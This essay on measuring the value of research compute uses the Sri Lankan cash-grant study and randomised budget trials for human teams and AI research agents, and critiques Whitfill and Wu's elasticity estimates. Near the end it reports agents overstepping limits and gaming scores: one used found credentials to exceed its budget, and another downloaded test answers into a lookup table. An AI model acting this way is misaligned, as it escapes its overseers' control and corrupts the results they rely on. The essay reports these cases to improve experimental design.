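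Owners had invested only 58 per cent of the cash grants in their businesses by the next survey. The researchers therefore compared firms by the amount offered, whatever the owners did with it. Each 100 rupees offered raised monthly profit by about 5.4 rupees and capital by 91 rupees. Dividing the increase in profit by the increase in capital, as in the Wald estimator, gives a return of about 5.9 per cent a month.

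That figure is somewhat too high because the grants affected more than capital. Owners who received the smaller grants also worked about 4.5 to 6 hours more a week, which breaks the exclusion restriction. The researchers had no second lottery for working hours, so they subtracted an estimated value of the owner's time from profits. This lowered the estimated return to between 4.6 and 5.3 per cent a month.

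A 1 per cent increase in capital raised profits by 0.38 per cent, with a standard error of 0.12. Ordinary regressions on firms without grants gave estimates between 0.12 and 0.26 per cent. De Mel and colleagues think the gap is mainly due to poorly measured capital rather than differences in ability.

Each grant also reduced the monthly profit of each other firm in the same trade within 500 metres by about 141 rupees. Much of this effect came from makers of bamboo products, because the government restricts the bamboo harvest and grant winners apparently bought up the supply. The estimated return barely changed when the researchers allowed for these losses, because winners and losers had about the same number of winners nearby.

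The benefits varied widely. Men's firms gained about 7 rupees a month per 100 rupees offered, while women's firms gained nothing on average. Owners with more schooling also gained more. Research teams may differ as much in how well they use compute.

Repeating the Sri Lankan design with research teams would cost far more. The grants totalled about $31,000, and the firms already existed and reported their profits every quarter. Someone would have to pay each research team for weeks of work to get a single result.

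### Designing a workable trial

The trial would assign budgets to teams of perhaps three researchers, since people who share code and experiments can't easily have separate budgets. All teams would start from the same recipe for a small language model and try to reduce the training compute it needs to reach a fixed loss. A team's progress is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it reduces that compute, so a team that halves it scores 0.69.

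The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, is a useful starting point. METR (2026) estimated, partly from interviews with two prolific contributors, that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. Contributions have arrived fairly regularly, which suits a trial because luck would account for more of the difference between teams if progress depended on rare breakthroughs. The contest has also produced methods that are useful more widely, including the Muon optimiser.

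The speedrun would need two changes. Organisers should count operations instead of time, because time also depends on how efficiently a team uses its chips. They should also use a larger model, because training runs near the record take less than two minutes, and even a modest budget pays for so many that extra compute might make little difference. If a full run of the larger model costs, say, $100, a low budget of $5,000 pays for 50 runs and a high budget of $50,000 pays for 500. Giving a few teams a budget in between would show whether each proportional increase in compute is equally useful.

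A budget can limit total operations, the number of chips in use at once, or both. Both limits matter because a team with 1,000 chip-hours could run one chip for six weeks or a thousand chips for an hour, and only the slower option lets it learn from each experiment before starting the next. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations by total operations and hardware capacity, and organisers could use it to choose realistic limits.

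Three people working full-time for eight weeks would put in 960 hours. At the speedrun's rate, that would produce about 60 improvements of 1 per cent each, which together would reduce the compute requirement by about 45 per cent. A much shorter trial would mostly reward quick tuning and might miss ideas that need several rounds of experiments.

Teams with larger budgets can make more attempts, so they would appear to make more progress even if the extra compute didn't help them find better methods. Training results vary by chance, and METR found that some apparent speedrun improvements by AI agents vanished when it tested them again. Among 100 attempts with equally good methods, the best will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average by luck, and among 1,000 it will score about 3.2 above. To prevent this bias, organisers should retrain each final recipe several times themselves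 and ignore the teams' earlier scores. They should also train it at ten times the usual scale, because some improvements help more in large runs.

Teams could use AI assistants to make up for a small compute budget, so all teams need the same allowance for AI assistance. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October. At that rate, three people would use $288,000 worth in eight weeks, nearly six times the high research budget. Organisers should also record working hours, since extra compute may encourage researchers to work longer, as the grants did in Sri Lanka.

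Past performance probably predicts much of the difference between teams. Organisers could hold a one-week qualifying round with equal budgets, pair teams with similar scores, and randomly give one team in each pair the high budget. If the qualifying score explains half of the variation in later progress, this pairing halves the number of teams the trial needs.

**Borrowed and unspent compute.** Low-budget teams may use chips from elsewhere, and high-budget teams may leave compute unused. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, the cloud provider Runpod created 5,100 codes for free compute, but entrants redeemed only 2,700 (53 per cent). Some codes may never have reached anyone, so this is only a rough guide to the share of entrants who would use an offer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip-hours of every workload so that outsiders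 can check a promised slowdown in AI development. Similar logs would show compute that teams borrowed within a company, but not chips they rented outside it.

Analysts should compare teams by the budget they drew, as the Sri Lankan researchers did. Leaving out teams that did not spend their budget would bring back selection bias, because those teams may have run out of good ideas. Suppose the high-budget teams are given ten times as much compute as the others and make 1.57 times as much progress. Dividing the logarithm of 1.57 (0.45) by the logarithm of 10 (2.30) gives an elasticity of 0.20. If the high-budget teams used only 4.5 times as much compute, dividing by the logarithm of 4.5 (1.50) instead gives a Wald ratio of 0.30. The 0.20 is the effect of offering a budget, and the 0.30 is the effect of using it, provided that unspent compute did not change how teams worked.

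**Shared ideas and shared chips.** If low-budget teams copy methods from high-budget teams, the gap between them shrinks and the trial understates the value of compute. To prevent this, organisers can keep all submissions secret until the end and give every team at an institution the same budget. Randomising by institution requires more teams, because colleagues' results tend to be similar. If teams share a cluster, high-budget teams could fill it and make the others wait, which would lead the trial to overstate the value of compute.

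Teams with small budgets have more reason to drop out. In the Sri Lankan study of grants to firms, 14.3 per cent of observations were missing for firms without grants and 9.6 per cent for firms with them. Depending on which firms were missing, the true return could have been anywhere from 2.6 to 6.7 per cent a month. Paying teams to complete the trial, regardless of their results, would reduce this uncertainty.

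### How many teams

With two equally large groups, the usual formula is

teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (elasticity × ln budget ratio)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. SD is the standard deviation of log progress among teams with the same budget. At an assumed value of 0.5, a team one standard deviation above average makes about 1.6 times as much progress as a typical one. Log progress is undefined for a team that finds nothing, so the final analysis would have to compare average progress between groups, which would require a similar number of teams.

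If the elasticity is 0.3, doubling the budget raises log progress by 0.3 × 0.693, or 0.21, and the trial needs 91 teams per group. A tenfold difference in budget raises log progress by 0.69, so 9 teams per group are enough.

| Ratio of high to low budget | Elasticity 0.15 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 364 | 91 | 41 |
| 4 | 91 | 23 | 11 |
| 10 | 33 | 9 | 4 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes a large sample, and a correction raises 9 to about 10. Unused compute would increase the number of teams needed much more. If only 53 per cent of the high-budget teams used their extra compute and the others spent no more than the low budget, a tenfold trial would need about 30 teams per group.

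These sample sizes are only large enough to show that compute has some effect, which few people doubt. With 9 teams per group and an estimate of 0.3, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. This means that ten times the compute could make progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3.2 times as fast, a range too wide to settle forecasters' disagreements about compute bottlenecks. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 would take about 37 teams per group. Even the Sri Lankan study, with 384 firms in the relevant regression, had a margin of error of more than 0.2 around its elasticity of 0.38.

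The standard deviation of 0.5 is a guess, and the required number of teams rises with its square. If the true value were 1.0, every figure in the table would be about four times as large. The qualifying round would give organisers a better estimate before they committed to a full trial.

### Cost, secrecy and scale

Labour would cost much more than compute. At the $150 an hour that METR uses for speedrun contributors, 960 hours of work would cost $144,000 per team. The table uses that figure and the budgets suggested above, with $10,000 as the high budget in the doubling trial. It leaves out the costs of AI assistants, staff and the final training runs.

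| Trial | Teams | Labour | Research compute | Margin of error for the elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold budget difference | 182 | $26.2 million | $1.4 million | ±0.2 |
| Tenfold difference, small trial | 18 | $2.6 million | $0.5 million | ±0.2 |
| Tenfold difference, larger trial | 74 | $10.7 million | $2.0 million | ±0.1 |

Widening the budget difference is therefore by far the cheapest way to gain precision. The larger tenfold trial would cost less than half as much as the twofold trial and have half the margin of error.

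A public contest would be cheaper still because entrants work without pay. Parameter Golf ran for six weeks, used $249,550 of compute credits and received more than 1,100 proposed changes. Organisers of a future contest could randomise the size of each entrant's credit at almost no extra cost. They would have less control than in a paid trial, since keen entrants could buy more compute and others could lose interest, but a contest would still be a sensible first attempt.

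AI companies could run the most informative trial, but they have the most to lose from publishing it because they keep their best methods secret. A lottery would also sometimes give chips to weaker projects. Companies could limit that loss by funding the strongest proposals as usual and drawing lots only among proposals that managers rank about equally. They could publish the elasticity without revealing any algorithms. The estimate would apply to the projects in the lottery, which may benefit less from compute than those funded as usual.

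The results of a small trial might also be wrong for frontier models. A $100 training run uses roughly a millionth of the compute of the largest runs. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. If Josephson is right that the most valuable algorithms can look useless in small experiments, the trial would understate the value of research compute.

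Organisers could partly test for this by varying the size of the model that teams have to improve. Suppose some teams work on a model whose full training run costs $1,000 instead of $100. These teams would need ten times the budget to keep up if progress depends on the number of full-size experiments, but much less if small experiments are a good guide to large ones. A consistent pattern across several sizes would make it more reasonable to extrapolate, though perhaps not over six orders of magnitude.

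The return for separate teams may also differ from the return for a whole company. If a company gives all its teams ten times the compute, several of them may discover the same improvement, and the company benefits from it only once. But teams in a company can build on one another's results, which a trial's secrecy rules prevent.

### Asking research managers instead

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey that would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The last question is needed because research may have diminishing returns even when both inputs grow together. Without it, an analyst could mistake those diminishing returns for a shortage of one input.

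Small differences in the answers would change the conclusion. Suppose a manager expects doubling both labour and compute to make progress 1.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu's formula for combining the two inputs, with equal weights, gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4 if the manager answers 1.2 for doubling either one alone, which would make compute a serious bottleneck. An answer of 1.3 gives an elasticity of about 3, which means labour can replace compute quite easily. Few managers could reliably tell the difference between 1.2 and 1.3.

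Asking about a tenfold increase would work better. With the same returns to scale, ten times the compute would make progress 1.5 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, and 2.7 times as fast if it is 2. Managers have less experience with such a large change, but the possible answers are far enough apart to be informative.

OpenAI's researchers have answered questions of this kind in a survey about what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If those losses are equally harmful and progress is proportional to a power of compute times a power of labour, the exponent on compute is about 1.4 times the exponent on labour. Scaled to add up to one, the exponents are 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 in Tadepalli's formula.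 This calculation is rough because it uses only two medians, and the researchers were judging the value of coding agents rather than predicting the effect of a budget cut.

The wording of a survey matters too. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people take on different tasks when they have AI. A manager with more compute might likewise start projects that were impossible before, so the survey has to define progress. Even careful questions may produce vague answers. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers' estimates of how much abundant AI labour would speed up progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

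Surveys are cheap enough that companies have no good reason to wait for a trial before running one. The organisers of a trial could check how far to trust survey answers by asking research managers to predict the results before the draw. Accurate predictions would make surveys inside AI companies much better evidence about budgets and models that no outside trial can afford.

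## Random budgets for AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues suggested agents as a cheaper substitute for human teams in a trial of random budgets. Several studies from 2026 come close to such a trial. In some, the experimenters set how much compute the agents used. In others, they set only an upper limit and recorded how much the agents chose to use, which reintroduces selection bias.

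### Identical copies

Human teams differ in skill, share ideas and drop out. With AI agents, an experimenter can start a hundred copies with the same model, instructions and code, then assign their computing budgets at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Software can stop each run when its budget runs out, and sealed containers keep the runs from copying each other.

Agents are also far cheaper than human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave human experts and AI models the same research problems. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. In the eight-week trial sketched above, labour would cost $144,000 for each human team.

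The savings have to go towards repeated runs, because identical agents get quite different results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times each. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores within a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst combinations' averages differed by only 0.0095. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations using the same model would come out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

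Random assignment is still useful when the agents are identical. Companies that host language models can change them without notice, so if all the low-budget runs took place on Monday and all the high-budget runs on Tuesday, an overnight change would look like an effect of compute. Mixing the low-budget and high-budget runs in random order prevents this.

### A budget that the experimenter can vary

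*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which agents pay for every experiment. The agent works in a container without AI chips and buys what it needs from five services, which train models, run them, supply output from stronger models, evaluate results and provide general computing. Each service checks the agent's remaining budget before starting work and records the cost afterwards. When the money runs out, the agent can buy nothing more, and any training run in progress stops. The agent can see its balance, so deciding what to spend becomes part of the research.

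The budget is in dollars rather than operations, and it also pays for training examples written by stronger models, so it covers some purchased AI labour as well as research compute.

Most runs had a budget of $500. To test the effect of a larger budget, Meng and colleagues repeated four of them with $1,000 each, using two agents on two benchmarks. Scores rose in three cases, two of them by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 0.06 lower. There was only one run for each combination of agent, benchmark and budget, so chance could account for any of these differences.

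The experimenters assigned these budgets, but the agents decided how much to spend, and none of the four runs exhausted its $1,000. A higher limit has no effect on an agent that would have stopped anyway, unless the larger balance changes its plans. A proper trial would need many runs at each budget and would compare the runs by assigned budget. If the agents mostly ignored the extra money, the assigned budget would be a weak instrument for spending.

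### Why spending can follow success

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run the same limit of 18,000 seconds of processor time and recorded how much each one used. Over 312 runs, the rank correlation between processor time used and score was +0.55 with the agent and model held fixed, and it was positive in all six combinations of agent and model. They warn that this does not show that more compute would raise scores, because an agent may run longer when its search is going well.

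Suppose an agent is run a hundred times with the same setup, and half the runs happen to try a good idea in the first few minutes. The idea scores 0.75 straight away, but the agents keep refining it without success and use 80 per cent of their budget. The other runs find nothing good, stop after using 20 per cent and score 0.73. Budget use and score then correlate perfectly, but only because early luck raised both. Making the unlucky runs use four times as much of their budget would not improve their scores.

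Holding the agent and model fixed does not remove this bias, because it arises within each run. The bias could also have the opposite sign. If agents stop as soon as they reach a good result and keep using compute when they are stuck, it could hide a real benefit of compute.

All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their compute budget still carried out the full 40 experiments they were allowed, which counts against the simplest version of the paper's explanation. These runs used less compute because their methods needed less, not because they gave up early. More compute-intensive methods may have raised the scores of the other runs, or agents may have turned to them after finding a promising approach.

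Randomly assigning the time limit would settle the question for this task. The existing software could limit half the runs to 4,500 seconds and half to 18,000. With 52 runs in each group, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.006 between the groups, while the average improvement over the starting program is 0.028. At list prices, the language model would cost about $50 for all 104 runs of the cheapest combination.

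Even recorded chip use is a poor measure of how much useful research the chips did. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight leading models used only 52 per cent of their chip time for work that the answer needed. In one run the chips were busy 93 per cent of the time, but the agent took 19 hours and $520 of chip time to reach an answer. *ComputeWise* replays the timing and results of recorded training runs, so experimenters can test agents without real chips. Repeating a test is therefore very cheap, but a replay cannot supply results for a new algorithm that nobody has trained.

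### Running for longer

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent conference papers, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. The main agent, which used GPT-5, had three attempts at each task, each limited to 12 hours on one chip and $10 for the language model. Only one of the 15 attempts beat the strongest older method, and gains typically levelled off after about nine hours.

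The researchers then gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, which did not improve the results. They chose these attempts by score, so the extra resources may have gone to those with the least room to improve. An attempt that had failed because of a bug might have gained more. The extension also increased chip time and the agent's own thinking together. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that agents spent much of their later time on retries and debugging, so the lack of improvement may reflect GPT-5's limitations more than the value of research compute.

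*TasteVal* suggests that newer agents make better use of long runs. It gave every attempt 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, and did not let the models stop until they had used up either those hours or a generous time limit. Only 1.3 per cent of model runs reached the time limit first, so nearly all used their full compute budget, but that budget was the same for every attempt. The study instead varied who chose the experiments, comparing 20 models and 24 human experts, and used the same coding agent to carry them out. In the last ten hours, 43 per cent of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 improved their result, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.

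Jaffe and Sherburn express a model's skill as a compute multiplier, the factor by which the model reduces the chip time needed to match the best expert's score. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. When the researchers cut off all the runs at smaller budgets of ten hours or more, its multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. If this holds more widely, better judgement multiplies effective compute by about the same factor whatever the budget.

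Measuring the effect of a ten-hour budget requires separate runs in which the agents know the limit from the start. Cutting off a 40-hour run at ten hours may understate what an agent can do in that time, because an agent that expects 40 hours may begin with slow experiments that produce useful results only later.

### Crossing research compute with agent labour

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave agents one, two, four or eight chips and 72 hours to work on 30 data science competitions. The scores below are the average percentage of human competitors that the agents beat.

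| Chips | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Here the experimenters varied compute themselves, and the benefit is clear up to four chips. But each chip came with its own agent, so eight chips also meant eight agents. The gain could come from extra experiments, extra thinking or both.

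*TasteVal* does the reverse, varying agent labour and fixing research compute at 40 hours. It varied how hard Opus 5.0 thought before and between experiments. The agent's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Moving from low to maximum effort therefore helped about as much as multiplying chip time by 2.2, although the estimates are imprecise. Thinking can evidently replace some experiments at this scale. The test does not show whether the extra thinking would help more or less with ten times the compute.

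A full design would vary both inputs independently. In the invented trial below, agents receive 10 or 100 chip-hours for experiments and $20 or $200 for thinking. Chip time costs $2.50 an hour, as in *TasteVal*. Doubling both inputs makes progress 1.6 times as fast, as in the earlier example with research managers. The last three columns show progress relative to the smallest budget under three elasticities of substitution, with equal weights on the two inputs.

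| Chip-hours | Thinking | Cost per run | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | $45 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | $20 | $270 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $200 | $225 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | $200 | $450 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Comparing the product of the gains from extra compute alone and extra thinking alone with the gain from both shows how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the product is about 2.3, well below the combined gain of 4.8, so the inputs are complements and thinking is a poor replacement for compute. At an elasticity of 2, the product is 7.3, well above 4.8, because either input can replace much of the other. The product equals the combined gain when the elasticity is 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

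The comparison has to use ratios. With subtraction, the combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains even at an elasticity of 2 (3.8 against 3.4), so the inputs would look harder to substitute than they are. A score with a maximum causes the opposite problem, because agents with large budgets of both inputs reach the maximum and the combined gain looks too small. The outcome should therefore be a quantity such as the logarithm of the compute saved in training, averaged over the runs in each group.

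With 100 runs in each of the four groups, the trial would cost $99,000, less than the labour of one human team. If log progress has a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed for human teams, the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio would be about 0.2. The true value would be +0.75 if the elasticity were 0.5 and −0.43 if it were 2, so the trial could easily distinguish the two cases. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the margin of error would be about 0.4, still smaller than the size of either value, though only just for an elasticity of 2.

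In more realistic projects, compute would be most of the cost. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign by agents to improve a language model after its initial training. It cost about $11,800, and the agents' thinking made up 9 per cent of that. Doubling the thinking would have added about $1,000, while doubling the chip time would have added nearly $11,000. Chips sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1 per cent of the time, so faster thinking would hardly have helped, and more thinking could help only by leading to better experiments.

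The organisers would also have to decide what counts as more labour. They could let one agent think for longer, use a better model or add more agents. With more agents, the result depends on whether they share what they learn. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues stopped eight agents from building on one another's solutions, the group levelled off at about the score that one agent with one chip eventually reached. A trial should let agents share in the same way within every run and prevent sharing between runs.

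Both budgets need to be enforced. In RSIGym, where the agents' own thinking was billed separately, Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model and used them to send 15 requests to models outside its budget. The researchers stopped the run and excluded it from the results. The requests cost only $0.06, but in a crossed trial a larger breach would give extra labour to agents that were supposed to have little. If agents with small budgets were more likely to do this, excluding them would bring back selection bias, so it would be better to remove the credentials beforehand.

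### From agents to human teams and frontier research

Agents are in one respect better subjects than people for the debate about a software intelligence explosion, which is about AI labour. Results for agents are a less reliable guide to human teams. In *TasteVal*, experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Extra compute might therefore help people and agents by different amounts.

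A small group of humans working on the same tasks at two budgets would provide a check on the agents' results. METR has proposed a related comparison for the NanoGPT speedrun, plotting performance against total spending on labour, AI and experiments for both humans and agents. Experimenters would still have to assign the budgets for these curves to show the effect of spending.

Short tasks leave out much of what frontier researchers do. Forty hours on one H100 is roughly 10^20 FLOP, about a millionth of the largest training runs, and companies run many experiments in parallel. The tasks also come with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no structural component that was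 new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either. A trial on such tasks would measure how compute helps researchers tune and combine known methods, but could miss its value in finding something like the Transformer.

Known solutions in the training data could also distort the estimate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that extra search may give an agent more chances to recall a winning competition entry, which would make compute look more valuable than it is. If the agent recalled the answer immediately, extra compute would look useless. ResearchGym uses papers that probably appeared after the models' training data ended and blocks web pages about them. *TasteVal* uses new tasks and keeps them private, which is safer but prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment.

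Gaming the score is a more serious threat, because an agent with a larger budget has more opportunities to find a shortcut. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores. In a separate test on 20 research tasks, the *AIRA2* agent beat the best published result on 11, but an audit raised concerns about five of those. On one, the agent had downloaded the test answers and built a table to look them up.

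Even agents that don't cheat can overfit to the score they are shown. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement remained. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had seen the final test tasks during development, so those agents' scores could be inflated in the same way.

The way agents are scored can determine whether an experiment finds any benefit from extra compute. With hidden test labels and a fixed scoring procedure, the *AIRA2* agent's score on eight chips rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. When the agents scored their own work, the score fell from 56.8 to 56.3 over the same period.

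## Wages as an instrument in a study of four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer how frontier companies choose between hiring researchers and running more experiments. Agents working on short tasks reveal little about this, so they used data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies minimise costs, their response to this change shows how easily they can substitute computing power for researchers. Because something else might affect both wages and compute use, Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument.

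Of their two conflicting estimates, the one that suggests a severe compute bottleneck is largely a product of how they measured research compute.

### What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu assume that the two inputs combine as

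research effort = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, H is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × H^(1−γ).

The table shows what different values of σ imply. The last column assumes that the two inputs have equal weights and start at equal amounts, and that compute then stays fixed.

| σ | Compute per researcher when relative wages double | Spending on compute relative to labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
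|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halves | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 0.7x | 2x |
| 1 | 2x | unchanged | no limit |
| 2.58 | 6x | 3x | no limit |

σ matters to the debate about a software intelligence explosion because it determines the limit in the last column. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sceptics had borrowed a σ estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast.

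In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithmic quality A improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × effort^λ. A low φ means ideas get harder to find, and a λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Once AI can do the research, an explosion on fixed hardware requires φ + λ > 1 if the inputs are substitutes and φ > 1 if they are complements. If φ > 1, a constant number of human researchers could also eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

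### From prices to an estimate

A company that wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost will shift its spending until the last dollar spent on compute adds as much as the last dollar spent on labour. If w is the wage and r is the price of compute, the formula for research effort then gives

w / r = ((1−γ) / γ) × (K / H)^(1/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ, taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into a straight line:

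ln (K / H) = σ · ln (γ / (1−γ)) + σ · ln (w / r)

The first term on the right is constant, so a regression of ln (K / H) on ln (w / r) has a slope of σ. The analyst needs data only on what companies buy, not on algorithms or model performance.

Raw compute may be the wrong input, however. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a fixed supply of chips pays for fewer useful experiments each time those runs grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, x · K / T. Here T is training compute, and x measures how well small experiments stand in for large ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation becomes

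ln (K / H) = constant + σ · ln (w / r) + (1−σ) · ln T

The two versions can give different results because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became cheaper, but a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly.

### Company records and guesswork

The sample runs through 2024 and covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Those years add up to 25 observations, but the regressions use 27.

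Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. This is not a problem if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant. The wage data are most reliable for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when financial statements reported total spending on staff. For other companies and years, the wage estimates come from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and rest on the assumption that salary makes up 40 per cent of total pay.

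The study measured the price of compute using rental rates from each company's cloud provider, adjusted for chip speed, and partly guessed which chips each company was using. Training compute for each year is the total for the company's models in Epoch AI's database, or the previous year's figure if the company had no major release. The study had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year.

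All the regressions include a constant for each company. The standard errors are in brackets.

| | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| First-stage F statistic | 124.94 | 9.88 |

An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that researchers can replace compute very easily.

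Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*. The average was 0.9, and it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two features of study design. Labour could well replace computing power in AI research more easily than it replaces capital in a factory, since researchers can design better experiments or run smaller ones. Forethought expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 for this reason, but the estimate of 2.58 is very high even compared with that range.

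The raw-compute estimate also depends on the sample. It stays at 2.30 for DeepMind alone, but falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.67, so it is too imprecise to establish that the inputs are substitutes.

A likely reason for the high estimate is that companies' use of compute grew for reasons other than its price. Investors gave them far more money, and researchers learned that larger models work better. Compute was getting cheaper throughout, so the regression attributes this growth to price. *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, a study of manufacturing, cites a 1978 proof that data on one economy over time are not enough to identify the elasticity. The analyst also needs price changes unrelated to whether new technology favours labour or capital.

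### Local wages as an instrument

Whitfill and Wu were worried that a general advance in AI research could make researchers more valuable, raising their wages, and also help each researcher use more compute. Wages and compute per researcher would then rise together even if companies ignored prices. Their instrument is therefore the general wage for skilled workers where each company is located, adjusted for exchange rates.

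Local wages should be relevant because an AI company competes with other local employers for staff. For example, when the pound fell sharply after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, London salaries fell in dollar terms. If DeepMind responded by hiring more people and renting less compute, σ could be estimated from the size of that response. But the referendum may also have made it harder to recruit researchers from the rest of Europe, which would affect hiring independently of wages.

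Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, used local wages in a similar way to study American manufacturing plants, with several instruments for the wages themselves. The estimated elasticities of substitution for all plants were between 0.3 and 0.5. Raval could compare many plants facing different wages, whereas Whitfill and Wu had four companies, two of them based in San Francisco.

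The exclusion restriction requires local wages to affect compute per researcher only through the relative price of labour. Whitfill and Wu argue that broad wage trends in one place are unlikely to change how a global company does research in the short run. This is a reasonable claim about technology, but local wages could be linked to compute in other ways. A technology boom in San Francisco raises wages and brings in investors, whose money pays for chips. AI companies may bid up local wages when they expand. High wages may also attract better researchers, who can use more compute.

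The first-stage F statistic measures how well the instrument predicts the price ratio after accounting for the controls. It is 124.94, far above the minimum of 10 that economists often use, but a shared time trend could produce such a high value. Most of the change in the price ratio came from cheaper compute, which local wages did not cause. If local wages simply rose over the same decade, they would predict the ratio well without showing much about how companies respond to wages. A constant for each year would remove trends that all four companies share, but the regressions have only company constants. The F statistic drops to 9.88 once training compute is included, which fits this explanation because training compute also grew over time. A shared trend would also explain why the instrument barely changed the raw-compute estimate, since 2.58 and 2.77 may both reflect that trend.

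Four companies are also too few for the usual standard errors. Whitfill and Wu clustered the standard errors by company to allow for similarities in a company's results from one year to the next. With only four clusters, this method tends to make estimates look too precise. A common rough correction is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96 when calculating a 95 per cent interval. The instrumented estimate for raw compute then has an interval of 1.8 to 3.8. For frontier-sized experiments, the interval is −1.1 to 1.3, so the data no longer rule out substitutes.

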